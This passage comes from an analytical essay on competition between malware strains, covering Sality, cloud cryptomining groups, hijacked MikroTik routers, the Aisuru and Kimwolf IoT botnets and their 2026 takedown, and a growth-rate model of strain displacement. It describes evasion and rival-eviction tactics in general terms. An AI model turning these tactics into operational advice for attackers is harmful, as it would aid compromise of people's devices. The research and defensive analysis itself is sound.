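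Sality also did not need to outcompete other malware. According to CrowdStrike, it could only install other malware. For the last eight years, this was mainly a program that replaced cryptocurrency addresses on a victim's clipboard with the operator's own. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000, a small return for eight years, but the botnet cost very little to run. The operator did sometimes try to expand it. CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?* reports that the population grew significantly from the summer of 2017, when Sality began using EternalBlue, a leaked exploit for Windows file sharing.

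The two Sality networks show how hard it can be for an improved strain to replace an old one. They ran versions 3 and 4 of the program, which came from the same operator but could not communicate with each other. Version 4 fixed a critical vulnerability in how bots downloaded files, yet in 2012 version 3's network was almost ten times as large. Both were still active in 2026. According to CrowdStrike, the operator could not update the part of Sality that infects files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, dividing the botnet instead of upgrading it. Hajime's operator, by contrast, could upgrade almost every bot in a day. The difference in size between the Sality networks may partly reflect how widely the operator released each version. Nobody seems to have measured how often one version replaced the other on the same computer.

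The same limitation eventually made Sality vulnerable, because its operator could not stop the bots from accepting as a peer any machine that answered correctly. Every 40 minutes, each bot checked whether the peers on its list were still online. CrowdStrike used these exchanges to replace the real peers with its own servers, until the bots could no longer receive anything from the operator. In The Record, CrowdStrike researcher Tillmann Werner called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted. Werner had also worked on the 2012 measurements, which found that Sality's system for rating peers made such attacks much harder.

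Officials did not name the operator, according to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026). The operation left the malware on the infected computers, where it remains active until someone removes it.

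## Mining malware competing for processors

Sality could share a computer with other malware and lose little, because replacing addresses on a clipboard takes almost no processor time. Malware that mines cryptocurrency uses as much processor time as it can get, because mining means running huge numbers of calculations for a chance to earn new coins. Most of this malware mines Monero, which ordinary processors can mine fairly efficiently, and the victim pays for the electricity or the rented server.

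In *A Floating Battleground*, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues tested XMRig, the usual mining program, on one of their own cloud servers. Processor use rose from an average of 13% to 100%, which would have raised the monthly bill from about $20 to $130. A second miner would have had to share the processor with the first, and each would have run at roughly half speed.

Two attack bots interfere with each other far less than two miners do. Suppose each bot floods a target 5% of the time, on its own schedule. For 5% of its attack time, a bot shares the connection and loses half its capacity, an overall loss of 2.5%. Evicting the other bot would therefore gain it very little, whereas a miner that evicts another miner doubles its income. Nearly 9% of infected devices in the 2018 Mirai contest carried more than one strain, and the botnets' operators may hardly have noticed. Fiser and Oliveira also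 say in *Tracking the Activities of TeamTNT* that miners evict rivals to avoid splitting the machine's resources.

Operators have less reason to remove rival miners when they limit their own. TeamTNT, a group that attacks cloud servers, capped its miner's processor use to avoid setting off alarms. Two miners capped at 40% each don't slow each other down, but together they use 80% of the processor, which the server's owner is more likely to notice. Each operator therefore still has some reason to remove the other's miner.

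### Hijacked MikroTik routers

*Just the Tip of the Iceberg* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019), reprinted in Bijmans's *Measuring Cybercrime* (2025), describes attackers who hijacked MikroTik routers to mine cryptocurrency on the computers of people browsing through them. When somebody opened an unencrypted web page, the router returned a page that contained a mining script and displayed the requested site inside it. The browser then mined until the user closed the window.

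Each script contained a key identifying the account that received the coins. The routers also returned this page to anyone who contacted them from the internet, so the researchers could read the current holder's key. They ran internet-wide scans twice a week from July 2018 to April 2019.

Researchers found mining scripts at 1,452,550 addresses in all, with a peak of 460,618 on December 19, 2018. Bijmans treats the first figure as a count of routers, about 70% of all MikroTik routers in use. That is probably too high, because providers reassign addresses and the same router can be counted more than once. The peak is a safer figure, at about 23% of the estimated two million routers.

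More than one key appeared on 55% of the routers, and five or more on 15%. Many of these changes were one operator switching its own keys rather than takeovers. Bijmans links 40 of the 140 keys to a single operator, because they appeared in four batches of ten with the same settings, and routers moved from one batch to the next in order. Spreading the routers over several accounts would have limited the damage if a mining service froze one account. He links four other keys together through shared servers and other activity, so there were at most about 100 operators. Reassigned addresses could also have created false takeovers and hidden real ones.

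Some operators did take over routers from rivals. The operator behind the key 4983e3 drew heavily on routers that already carried other keys. Infection also made routers easier for rivals to find, because the public search engine Shodan could list them once they were returning the mining page. In 54% of cases, a new key appeared on a router that Shodan already listed.

The new operator often replaced only the page and left the previous operator's program in place. Some routers kept contacting the previous operator's server for updates even after their page had switched to an apparently unrelated key. Operators couldn't share the page because a router returned only one at a time. The old program had almost no effect on the new operator while it was idle, although it could have helped the previous one return.

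The study reports how long each address stayed infected, whichever keys appeared there, but not how long each campaign kept its routers. Half of the infections ended within 18 days, and 30% lasted more than 50 days. Bijmans attributes the losses to patching, but some routers had probably changed address. Comparing each key's total with its peak gives a rough idea of turnover.

| Key | Addresses held at any time | Most held at once | Peak as share of total | Estimated monthly revenue |
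|---|---|---|---|---|
| hsFAjj | 223,844 | 167,182 | 75% | $71,000 |
| 4983e3 | 117,502 | 64,539 | 55% | $140,000 |
| f6c7f3 | 102,241 | 36,059 | 35% | Not in top ten |
| tD2a2P | 71,513 | 61,835 | 86% | Not in top ten |
| 48zUYB | 52,181 | 26,122 | 50% | $222,000 |

The key tD2a2P at one point held 86% of all the addresses it ever had, so it can't have replaced many of them. The key f6c7f3 never held more than 35% of its addresses at once, so they turned over much faster.

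Soon after the key hsFAjj appeared in July 2018, it was on about 70% of all infected routers. It was never on more than 167,182 routers, so by December 19 its share was at most 36%. Its share could have fallen that far even if no rival had evicted it from a router, because the total number of infected routers was still growing. Some routers had also switched from hsFAjj to other keys that probably belonged to the same operator.

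Routers with a lot of web traffic tended to carry only a few keys, which suggests that they seldom changed hands and that operators didn't fight hardest over the most productive machines. Six of the ten routers that earned the most were in Iraq, although Brazil and Indonesia had the most infections. Operators probably couldn't judge a router's traffic from outside, so they took whatever their scans and lists turned up.

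Holding more routers did not bring in more money. On Bijmans's estimates, the key 48zUYB earned about $4.26 a month for each address it ever held, and the key hsFAjj earned about 32 cents. These amounts are too high for late 2018, when Monero averaged about $92, because he used a price of $253 to allow comparison with an earlier study. The ratio between the two keys' earnings doesn't depend on the price.

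Most of these routers did not infect each other. The researchers found 948 that scanned their neighbors for vulnerable routers, but most scanning came from elsewhere, so a key's growth depended mainly on how much its operator scanned and infected. Many operators seem to have deliberately kept their campaigns at a steady size, replacing lost routers without taking every one available. A few also used the routers to relay other people's traffic, which later botnet operators turned into a business.

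The contest ended for reasons other than rivalry between operators. Most operators had stopped replacing lost routers by December 2018, after a steep fall in the price of Monero. In late January 2019, about 87% of the infected routers suddenly disappeared from the scans, across all keys and countries, and the researchers never found out why.

### Pacha and Rocke

On cloud servers, the miner usually runs on the infected machine, so two miners compete directly for its processor. One of the best-known rivalries was between two groups, Pacha and Rocke. Pacha's miner first appeared on September 18, 2018, according to *Pacha Group Deploying Undetected Cryptojacking Campaigns on Linux Servers* (Sanmillan, 2019). Sanmillan's employer, the security company Intezer, reported that the miner was already scanning servers for other miners and removing them.

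By May 2019, Pacha was targeting Rocke in particular. In *Pacha Group Competing against Rocke Group for Cryptocurrency Mining Foothold*, Sanmillan (2019) found that the list of programs Pacha's miner tried to remove included several file names known from Rocke's malware. The list also included security products, such as Alibaba's, and malware that had exploited a flaw in Atlassian's software.

New versions had a second list, of internet addresses, and changed the server's settings so that traffic to those addresses never left the machine. Rival miners that survived the deletions or arrived later could then no longer reach their operators at those addresses. Rocke could get around the block by moving to new addresses. The list has about 60 different addresses, several entered more than once, which suggests that somebody pasted it together from different sources. Sanmillan could connect only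 some of the addresses to Rocke.

Rocke's malware had a list of rival miners too, according to TechRadar's *Cryptomining gangs go to war over unsecured Linux systems*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the contest lasted nearly two years. It also found that Rocke had started by copying code published by a third group, 8220, and that TeamTNT's code for removing Alibaba's security software was copied from a group called Kinsing. Programmers spread useful traits between rivals by copying them, as with Mirai's passwords.

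The evidence that Pacha and Rocke fought over servers consists almost entirely of lists in their code. The lists show that each group intended to evict rivals, but not how often the two met on a server or which one won. Nobody seems to have measured either group's share before and after Pacha added its new list. Security Affairs' *Pacha Group declares war to rival crypto mining hacking groups* relies on Intezer's findings, and CERT-EU's *Hacking groups compete for cryptojacking cloud-based infrastructure* (2019) relies on public information, so the talk of a war adds little to the evidence.

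Outlaw, another mining group, has a list of rival malware to remove that is much like its competitors' lists, but Fuentes and colleagues rarely saw Outlaw need it. Outlaw gets into servers mainly by guessing passwords, while its main competitors exploit software flaws. Outlaw's script also removes earlier versions of the group's own malware, so finding such a script doesn't always mean that one group is competing with another.

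### Kinsing, 8220 and TeamTNT

The Kinsing and 8220 groups both exploited flaws in Oracle's WebLogic server software, and Fuentes and colleagues saw them remove each other's miners, sometimes several times a day on the same server.

The lists worked like primitive antivirus programs. A group could protect its miner by changing the program's name or location, but only until its rival updated the list. Kinsing then began varying its file names and locations from server to server and deleting its setup files, which left little for a fixed list to match. In one case, 8220 broke into a server held by Kinsing seven times within a few days. Kinsing evicted it within 13 minutes each time and kept mining throughout.

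Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* (2020) reports that such removal routines were becoming more common in the malware its honeypots caught. Some miners ended any process that used a lot of processor time, including legitimate programs. This method needs no list of names, so it works against rivals the programmer has never heard of. It also favors newcomers, because an established miner has to survive all of them and each needs to find it only once.

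The seven failed break-ins are good evidence that Kinsing's changes to its malware worked on one server, but the effect of those changes on its overall share is much less clear. For January to August 2021, Fuentes and colleagues counted "beacons", the signals that infected machines send to a group's control servers. Kinsing and 8220 led with more than 2,000 a month, while Outlaw had between 101 and 269 and TeamTNT between 18 and 64. These counts are rough. For example, Kinsing's daily figure of 25 to 50 would give at most about 1,500 a month, which is less than its reported monthly figure. There is also no comparison of Kinsing's share before and after it changed its malware.

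8220 grew without winning its contest with Kinsing. It was about ten times as active in 2021 as in 2020, although its methods had barely changed. Fuentes and colleagues attribute the increase to its use of newly discovered flaws. New ways into servers seem to have affected its size more than the loss of machines to Kinsing did, much as a single new password had mattered more to MASUTA than its lockout.

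TeamTNT was the most openly hostile of the groups. Fiser and Oliveira list campaigns named "Kinsing Killer" and "Competitor Killer" among its activities in 2020 and early 2021. Fuentes and colleagues think it may at first have deliberately looked for servers that Kinsing had already infected. This would have saved some searching, because those servers were known to be vulnerable. According to Cysiv's *TeamTNT the First Cryptojacking Worm to Steal AWS Credentials* (2020), the malware reported any running Kinsing process to its control server. TeamTNT's operators could therefore have counted how often they found Kinsing, but no such count is public. However many competitors it removed, TeamTNT still produced only about as many beacons in a month as Kinsing did in a day.

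The group Kek Security, whose bot can both mine cryptocurrency and flood websites with traffic, rarely removed rival malware, even though it shared targets with Kinsing and 8220. This fits the idea that operators of attack bots have less reason to remove rivals, but the support is weak because 8220 also installed a flooding tool and still removed its rivals.

### A worm that evicts without mining

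SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* (2026) describes a worm that removes a rival's malware but does not mine cryptocurrency. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found the worm on April 28, 2026. PCPJack spreads between cloud servers and steals passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. One of its first steps on a new server is to delete the tools of a group called TeamPCP.

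Competition for processor time can't explain this. Two thieves can hold the same password until its owner changes it, but a rival could still make it less valuable by using it first or by alerting the owner. TeamPCP had installed miners in several of its campaigns, and a miner that slows a server could well attract attention.

The worm targets many of the services that TeamPCP attacked in its early campaigns, so SentinelLABS suspects that a former member of the group wrote it, but concedes that it has no evidence. SentinelLABS also notes that the worm singles out TeamPCP, although many other groups steal passwords from cloud servers. A personal grudge would explain that choice better than competition for passwords, which should have made the other groups targets too.

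PCPJack also reports to its operator whether it has replaced TeamPCP on each server. The operator may therefore know how often this succeeded, but SentinelLABS gives no figure.

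## Aisuru, RapperBot and Kimwolf, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 the largest botnet of home routers, cameras and video recorders was Aisuru, which KrebsOnSecurity (2025) traces to the Mirai code leaked in 2016. Its main rival, RapperBot, collapsed that August after US authorities arrested its alleged operator. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru and three other botnets, including Kimwolf, a much larger network of Android TV boxes. Both times, other operators quickly went after the same devices.

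### Aisuru and RapperBot

RapperBot is older than Aisuru. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* dates the first public description of RapperBot to July 2022 and reports that it had more than 50,000 bots from March 2025. XLab first described Aisuru in August 2024. That year, Aisuru took part in attacks on the distribution platform for the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*.

Aisuru and RapperBot competed for devices running NVMS9000, a program used in video recorders. According to XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?*, the competition was intense, and Aisuru's operators often taunted RapperBot in public after taking a device. These boasts are weak evidence of how many recorders changed hands, and XLab gives no count.

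Aisuru's developer had also prepared the program for attacks by rivals. Many botnet programs, like Mirai, use none of the device's own code libraries and delete their file once they are running. Deleting the file made Mirai harder to find in 2016, but by 2025 other malware treated both traits as signs of a competitor and killed any program that had them. Aisuru therefore loads some of the device's standard libraries, keeps its file and gives its process the name of an ordinary system program.

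Aisuru's bots can send their operators a report on the "killer", presumably the part of the program that removes rivals. The group may therefore know how many times its bots have removed a rival.

Aisuru's most sudden growth apparently came through a hacked update server and had little to do with evictions. An anonymous informant told XLab that in April 2025 a member of the group broke into the server that distributed software updates for Totolink, a maker of cheap routers. Routers that fetched an update could then install Aisuru, and the botnet soon passed 100,000 devices. The informant wanted Aisuru shut down and so had a reason to exaggerate. XLab could not verify the identities of the people involved, but its own records matched several details of the story, including a domain registered that month to deliver the malware.

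The Totolink infections did not depend on how well Aisuru's existing bots spread. The update server would have delivered RapperBot to the same routers if RapperBot's operator had broken in first.

### How much Aisuru gained from RapperBot's fall

XLab dates the arrest of RapperBot's alleged author, a 22-year-old from Oregon, to August 6, 2025. KrebsOnSecurity reported the charges on August 19. Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs says in CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* that the arrest and the seizure of RapperBot allowed Aisuru and Kimwolf to reach full strength.

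Estimates of Aisuru's size before and after the arrest disagree. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) repeats the figures from Black Lotus Labs, and Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) gives the highest estimate.

| Date | Estimated size of Aisuru | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2025 | Over 300,000 | Leaked screenshot of the operators' control panel, reported by XLab |
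| Around the time of the arrest | About 50,000 a day | Black Lotus Labs, in FastNetMon |
| Some weeks later | About 200,000 a day | Black Lotus Labs, in FastNetMon |
| Mid-September 2025 | About 300,000 | Reports cited by XLab |
| Autumn 2025 | About 500,000, double the number four weeks earlier | Cloudflare |

If the screenshot is genuine, Aisuru was as large in April as in mid-September, and RapperBot's fall had not increased Aisuru's net size by then. According to the Black Lotus Labs figures, however, Aisuru gained three-quarters of its September bots after the arrest.

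The screenshot came from Aisuru's enemies, who tagged Interpol when they posted it and had good reason to choose a moment when the botnet looked large. It could still be accurate, because a control panel counts all the bots that connect, while an outside company sees only those that contact servers it knows about. Aisuru may also have lost many Totolink routers over the summer, although XLab reports that its size held steady after Totolink fixed the server.

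The size of Aisuru's attacks gives only a rough estimate of how many bots it had. In May 2025 it hit KrebsOnSecurity with 6.35 terabits (trillions of bits) per second. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) credits RapperBot with about 6 terabits per second from roughly 100,000 recorders, while Meyer's *The $30 Trojan horse* (2026) puts RapperBot at 30,000 to 50,000 bots. If each Aisuru bot sent as much traffic as a RapperBot bot, the May attack would have needed between 32,000 and 106,000 bots. That range fits the count of 50,000 better than the number in the screenshot, but the operators may not have used every bot.

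Devices taken from RapperBot can explain only part of Aisuru's growth. Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the RapperBot takedown freed about 95,000 devices and that Aisuru took more than a quarter of them. A quarter is about 24,000 devices, or 16% of the 150,000-device increase that Black Lotus Labs recorded. Even if Aisuru had taken all 95,000, the other 55,000 would have had to come from elsewhere.

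Aisuru probably also gained indirectly, because once RapperBot stopped scanning, one fewer botnet was competing for recorders that rebooted or came online for the first time. The counts don't separate this effect from the results of Aisuru's own new exploits.

Other botnets soon took over the freed devices. Damian Menscher, a security engineer at Google, called it a race. Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets had divided RapperBot's devices among themselves, and that a cleaned device is generally reinfected within minutes. His estimate comes from general experience, not from measurements of this episode. In the Mirai contest of 2018, the average wait was 33 hours.

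It is also unclear how many of these takeovers were evictions. Hamid writes that the FBI removed the old malware, but Dobbins mentions only arrests and seized control servers. Those actions would have left RapperBot running and able to keep rivals out. Aisuru therefore probably took many of the devices after reboots, although it may have killed some active copies of RapperBot.

Cloudflare has some evidence that Aisuru then became better at keeping the devices it had infected. In an early sample, 74% of attacking addresses were active for two days or less. Between October 1 and 9, the share of attack traffic from returning addresses rose from 43% to nearly 87%, which Cloudflare interprets as the botnet stabilizing. But an infected device appears in this data only when the operators use it in an attack. If they used the same devices more often in October, the share would have risen even if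 infections lasted no longer.

### Kimwolf and the devices behind the router

Kimwolf spread to devices that older botnets could not reach. Cheap Android TV boxes usually sit behind a home router that blocks unexpected connections from the internet, so a bot that probes addresses at random never reaches them. Many of these boxes run residential proxy software, which relays paying customers' traffic through the owner's home connection so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Nokia explains that a flaw in most of this software also let a customer reach an unprotected maintenance service on the box. Kimwolf's operators could therefore rent access to a proxy network and take over the boxes in it.

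Formosa called these boxes an "untapped population" that no other botnet had been able to reach. Meyer estimates that 100 to 200 million devices are vulnerable to this kind of attack, compared with a peak of about one million active bots for older botnets. His 100- to 200-fold ratio overstates the difference because it compares vulnerable devices with infected ones.

Kimwolf still grew very quickly. According to FastNetMon, the operators began changing their servers and malware in early October 2025, and infections then rose by 300% within days, to about 800,000 active bots by the middle of the month. The security company Synthient later put the total above two million, and Meyer gives about three million at the peak.

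XLab estimated that Kimwolf had more than 1.8 million bots, close to the number of IP addresses it saw on December 4. It could see unusually many that day because somebody had just taken down some of Kimwolf's other control servers, and their bots were trying the one XLab had registered. XLab's daily count later fell to around 200,000 only because the operators had moved their bots to new servers.

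Before its 300% rise to 800,000 bots, Kimwolf would have had about 200,000, the same number that Black Lotus Labs had counted for Aisuru a few weeks earlier. Some of the first Kimwolf bots could well have been Aisuru bots with a new program, though the match may be a coincidence. Black Lotus Labs found that the operators' servers first hosted malware that connected to Aisuru's control servers, and later a replacement that connected to new ones. XLab found an Android app from October that carried Aisuru. It suspects that the group wrote Kimwolf because Android security products detected Aisuru too easily.

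XLab is confident that one group ran both Kimwolf and Aisuru. The same certificate signed the apps that carried them, and one script found on a server in December installed both. From September to November the two ran on the same devices, and the group had no reason to make either one remove the other. When Kimwolf passed Aisuru in attack traffic in November, as Meyer reports, the group was moving its business to the newer program.

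The overlap also affects the counts of Aisuru. XLab suspects that Kimwolf took part in many of the attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru. Cloudflare's list of Aisuru domains includes the one that XLab used to identify Kimwolf, so Cloudflare's figure of 500,000 probably includes some Kimwolf bots. Kimwolf's growth may therefore explain part of the doubling in four weeks.

Defenders attacked the control servers throughout the winter. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs had blocked traffic to more than 550 of them since early October, and FastNetMon adds that the operators sometimes restored service within hours. By mid-December, unknown parties had also taken down Kimwolf's domains at least three times. The operators responded by publishing their server addresses through the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain company could delete them, and boasted of having hundreds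 of servers. A version that Unit 42 found on February 3, 2026 also had a backup on the anonymity network Tor. These changes helped the operators keep control of their bots but did not help a bot survive a rival on the same device.

### JackSkid and Mossad

Two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, look like competitors because they infected some of the same kinds of device. Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* reports that JackSkid guesses default passwords on devices that accept remote logins, and that Mossad enters Android TV boxes through the same maintenance service as Kimwolf. US prosecutors allege that JackSkid, like Kimwolf, infected devices that a firewall would normally protect.

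Nokia's researchers, by contrast, found links between the operations behind the record attacks. They had expected to find one criminal operation and at first seemed to have found five, including a botnet called Cecilio, but the five shared tools, password lists and servers. Aisuru, JackSkid and Kimwolf all used the same unusual modification of an encryption method, and two supposedly unrelated botnets had the same 15 port numbers in the same order.

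A match like that can't be explained by chance, but it could result from copying, as with the list of networks found in both Hajime and Mirai. Shared servers and signing certificates are much better evidence of a common operator, because a rival can't normally use them without the owner's help. Meyer cites both when he describes Aisuru, JackSkid and Kimwolf as one operation with several code bases. He does not include Mossad in that description, and Nokia considers Cecilio only loosely connected.

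JackSkid was therefore probably a sister botnet of Kimwolf, but Mossad may have been a real competitor or another partner. Neither Nokia nor the prosecutors report how many devices either botnet held or took from the others.

### The takedown of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, US investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other equipment used to control the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) also reports that Canada and Germany moved against the botnets' operators at the same time, and that the four botnets together had infected more than three million devices. Meyer's peak figure for Kimwolf alone is about as high, so Kimwolf may have shrunk over the winter, or the two estimates may use different methods.

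Court documents list the number of attack commands that each botnet issued. Aisuru, which KrebsOnSecurity (2026) identifies as the oldest of the four, issued more than 200,000, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. These numbers are a poor guide to size, since Kimwolf had the most devices but its operators used them mainly as proxies. XLab counted 1.7 billion attack commands from Kimwolf in three days of November 2025, a burst it thought may have been purely for show. The court figures must measure something else, perhaps whole attacks instead of individual targets.

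In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf.

The seizures did not clean the devices, and most of the TV boxes still had the flaw that had let Kimwolf in.

### Who took the devices

According to Nokia, by June 2026 Kimwolf was inactive and more than 20 botnets were competing for the same pool of devices. Most of the new botnets do not seem to have been pieces of Kimwolf, although Nokia describes the change as Kimwolf fragmenting. The proxy flaw had become public, and other groups were using it. Meyer lists three botnets from March that he considers independent: Katana, CECbot and Drifter. CECbot can make a television appear to be off while the bot keeps running. Drifter has its own code base and launched an attack from 80,000 sources.

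At least one competitor was in place before the police acted. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) summarizes a Nokia Deepfield report of March 18 on a new Mirai-based strain, probably Katana. The strain had infected tens of thousands of Android TV boxes, removed competing malware and installed apps to survive reboots. It scanned less than earlier Mirai strains did, and apparently relied more on lists of vulnerable devices that someone else had found. Meyer dates CECbot to March 20 and Drifter to March 28, one and nine days after the police acted. That is little time to write a botnet from scratch, so their developers had probably started while Kimwolf was still running.

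Individual botnets are now much smaller. Nokia reports that the median attack fell from hundreds of thousands of devices to between 20,000 and 30,000. Over the same year, the number of devices used in attacks on a given day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million.

Much of that increase came while Kimwolf was still spreading, so the takedown cannot account for all of it. *The $30 Trojan horse*, which Meyer finished no earlier than March 28, gives five million devices a day, and *The $30 attack box* (Meyer, 2026), a later version of the talk, gives eight million. The additional three million may have come after the takedown, but the first talk could also have used older data.

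The totals are also hard to reconcile with the size of the attacks. Twenty botnets of 30,000 devices would total only 600,000. Either a few botnets are far larger than the median attack suggests, or operators use only a small share of their devices at a time. Nokia does not break the total down by botnet, so it isn't possible to tell which successor took the most boxes from Kimwolf, or how many the successors infected that Kimwolf had never held.

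The speed of recovery is a little clearer. The proxy networks whose control servers had gone down moved to other servers and returned to their earlier size within weeks. Nokia also describes a lasting fall in proxy traffic from the United States, with traffic from Brazil replacing much of it. But its chart caption attributes the US fall to the disruption of IPIDEA, a proxy network that Kimwolf exploited, so the March takedown may not have caused it. Brazil already had the most Kimwolf addresses in XLab's December 2025 count, with 14.6% against 9.6% for the United States.

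Aisuru may have recovered too. Censys checked a public database of reported malware servers and found that only 9% of Aisuru's control servers were still active after the takedown. Within four months, the number of known servers was more than double what it had been before the takedown. Volunteers contribute to this database, and a famous botnet attracts more reports, so Censys advises using the figure only to judge the direction of change, not its size. More servers also don't necessarily mean more bots, since an operator who expects seizures has good reason to keep spares.

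Censys also counted devices whose Android maintenance service was open to the internet. The number fell by more than 500 right after the takedown and later returned to about its level of a year earlier. That drop is tiny compared with a botnet of two or three million devices. Most of Kimwolf's boxes were behind home routers, where an internet scan can't find them, so this count is a poor measure of the devices the botnets were competing for.

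### Later entrants

C0XMO is a variant of Gafgyt, or BASHLITE, Mirai's first rival, so its lineage is older than that of most of these botnets. *IoT Botnet C0XMO Adds Competitor-Killing Capability* (Paganini, 2026) reports that FortiGuard Labs discovered it in March 2026. It enters routers through a flaw in the DD-WRT software known since 2021. *Inside the Cross-Platform Propagation of a New Gafgyt Variant C0XMO* (SecuriTricks, 2026), which summarizes FortiGuard Labs' June report, says that C0XMO can survive a reboot and removes competing botnets.

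The router software flaw that C0XMO exploits gives no access to TV boxes behind a router. C0XMO's timing makes it look like a successor to the four botnets, but if it gained from their takedown at all, it more likely took devices from Aisuru or JackSkid than from Kimwolf. Neither account gives C0XMO's size.

Some of the new strains do not persist on the devices they infect. A Mirai-based botnet called xlabs_v1, which the security company Aviatrix dates to May 2026, targets Android TV boxes and kills rival malware. It cannot survive a reboot, so its operators have to keep infecting the same boxes, much as the Mirai operators of 2018 did. IranBot's operators seem to care even less about keeping any one version running. Nokia Deepfield describes three builds in six weeks, each cruder than the last but with a wider reach. The build now spreading has no encryption. This is some evidence against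 the idea that competition always produces more sophisticated malware, although the later builds may have reached further because the operators put in more effort.

Proxy income continued to attract newcomers. In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described another Mirai descendant that turns devices into lasting proxies.

IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet, active since late 2025, that survives reboots and kills competing programs. Researchers counted only about 2,015 active bots in mainland China between September 3 and 8, 2026, but the count leaves out other countries, so the whole botnet may be much larger. FlyLegit infects some devices through a 2018 Dasan router flaw that Hajime and Mozi had also used. Enough of those routers were apparently still vulnerable eight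 years later to make the exploit worth including.

### XCPE

A botnet can also reach a million devices without racing rivals to infect them. XCPE, or x.cpe, which Google disrupted in November 2026, came built into the set-top boxes it controlled. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that their manufacturer, Videostrong, developed and ran the backdoor for profit.

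Because Videostrong made the boxes, it could infect them before any rival, without scanning for devices or guessing passwords. Aisuru had gained a similar advantage by breaking into a Totolink server, but only until Totolink fixed it.

Videostrong then sold other criminals access to the boxes and loaded their programs onto the devices. Some of these programs committed advertising fraud, some turned the box into a proxy, and others installed further malware. Videostrong arranged for the buyers to share the devices, since it earned more by selling access to several of them than by keeping the boxes to itself. A buyer who deleted another's program would have reduced Videostrong's income, and Videostrong could presumably have stopped serving that buyer.

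Competition may still have reached the boxes later. If the proxy programs had the same flaw that Kimwolf exploited, Videostrong's customers could have opened the boxes to outsiders who paid the company nothing. The customers also had other ways to distribute their programs. Google took down the customers' control servers too, which it expected to cut them off from at least 10 million more devices.

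## How fast one strain displaces another

Kimwolf's infections rose by 300% within days in October 2025. The mining key hsFAjj's share of hijacked MikroTik routers fell from about 70% to 36% or less over about five months of 2018. These figures can't be compared directly because the first measures a change in size and the second a change in share. A fair comparison needs the sizes of both rivals in each case over time, and evidence that they targeted the same machines.

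### The ratio of two strains

If strains A and B grow exponentially at rates rA and rB per day, the ratio of their sizes follows a simple rule:

ln(B/A) after t days = ln(B/A) at the start + (rB − rA) × t

The natural logarithm of the ratio of A's infected machines to B's changes each day by the difference between the two strains' growth rates. Suppose A starts with ten machines for every one of B's, and two weeks later B has ten for every one of A's. The ratio has changed by a factor of 100. Since ln 100 is 4.61, B's growth rate must have exceeded A's by an average of 4.61/14, or 0.33 a day.

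At a steady 0.33 a day, B would take about two days to go from 1% to 2% of the infected machines, about two days to go from 50% to 67%, and two weeks to go from 1% to 50%. A new strain that will eventually displace the old one can therefore look negligible for much of the process.

Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, argues that the strength of selection should be measured by the difference between two growth rates, and that the ratio biologists often use misstates it. If one pair of strains grows at 0.2 and 0.1 a day and another at 2.1 and 2.0, the faster strain grows twice as fast as its rival in the first pair and only 5% faster in the second. But the difference is 0.1 a day in both pairs, so the balance between the strains shifts equally quickly. When comparing species, Chevin also multiplies the difference by the generation time. For botnets a rate per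 day is more useful, because operators and defenders both work in days.

The log ratio also has the practical advantage of cancelling constant counting errors. If a telescope detects 10% of A's machines and 30% of B's, the measured ratio of B to A is three times too high every day, but the daily change in the log ratio is still correct. Errors that change over time still distort it. XLab's count of Kimwolf fell from about 1.8 million to 200,000 when the operators moved their bots to other servers. That is a drop of 2.2 on the log scale, though the botnet may not have lost any machines.

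*Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the rule to predict contests between cancer cell lines from their separate growth rates, but only where the lines grow exponentially and do not interact. Botnet strains often break the second condition by evicting each other. The difference in their growth rates still describes how their ratio changed on a given day, but nobody could have predicted that difference from how each strain spreads on its own.

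### Growth into free machines

In Vietnam, MASUTA grew from 810 hosts to 3,455 in a day. That is a growth rate of ln(3,455/810) ≈ 1.45 a day, more than four times the rate in the two-week example. But the growth came from a new password, which probably let MASUTA infect devices its rivals did not hold. If a rival in Vietnam kept all its machines that day, MASUTA did not displace it, yet the log of the ratio of MASUTA's hosts to the rival's still rose by 1.45.

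The best-known speeds in the malware literature have the same limitation. Antonakakis and colleagues compare initial doubling times of nine minutes for Blaster, 37 for Code Red and about 75 for Mirai. These correspond to growth rates of about 111, 27 and 13 per day (ln 2 divided by the doubling time in days).

No worm could sustain that growth rate for long, and Mirai doubled only every 3.2 hours on average during its first 20 hours. Estimates of doubling time also depend on how the growth curve is fitted to the data. Staniford and colleagues' estimate for Code Red of 1.8 new infections per infected server per hour implies a doubling time of 23 minutes rather than 37.

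Doubling times describe growth when almost every vulnerable machine was free, so even exact ones would not measure how fast one strain displaces another. Once the machines are occupied, the same program may not grow at all. Chevin shows a similar problem in laboratory cultures. If two types of microbe have the same maximum population, the faster-growing one gains ground while there is room, but its advantage shrinks to nothing as the culture fills. Early growth rates would then greatly overstate how fast one type replaces the other.

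### A model of two strains

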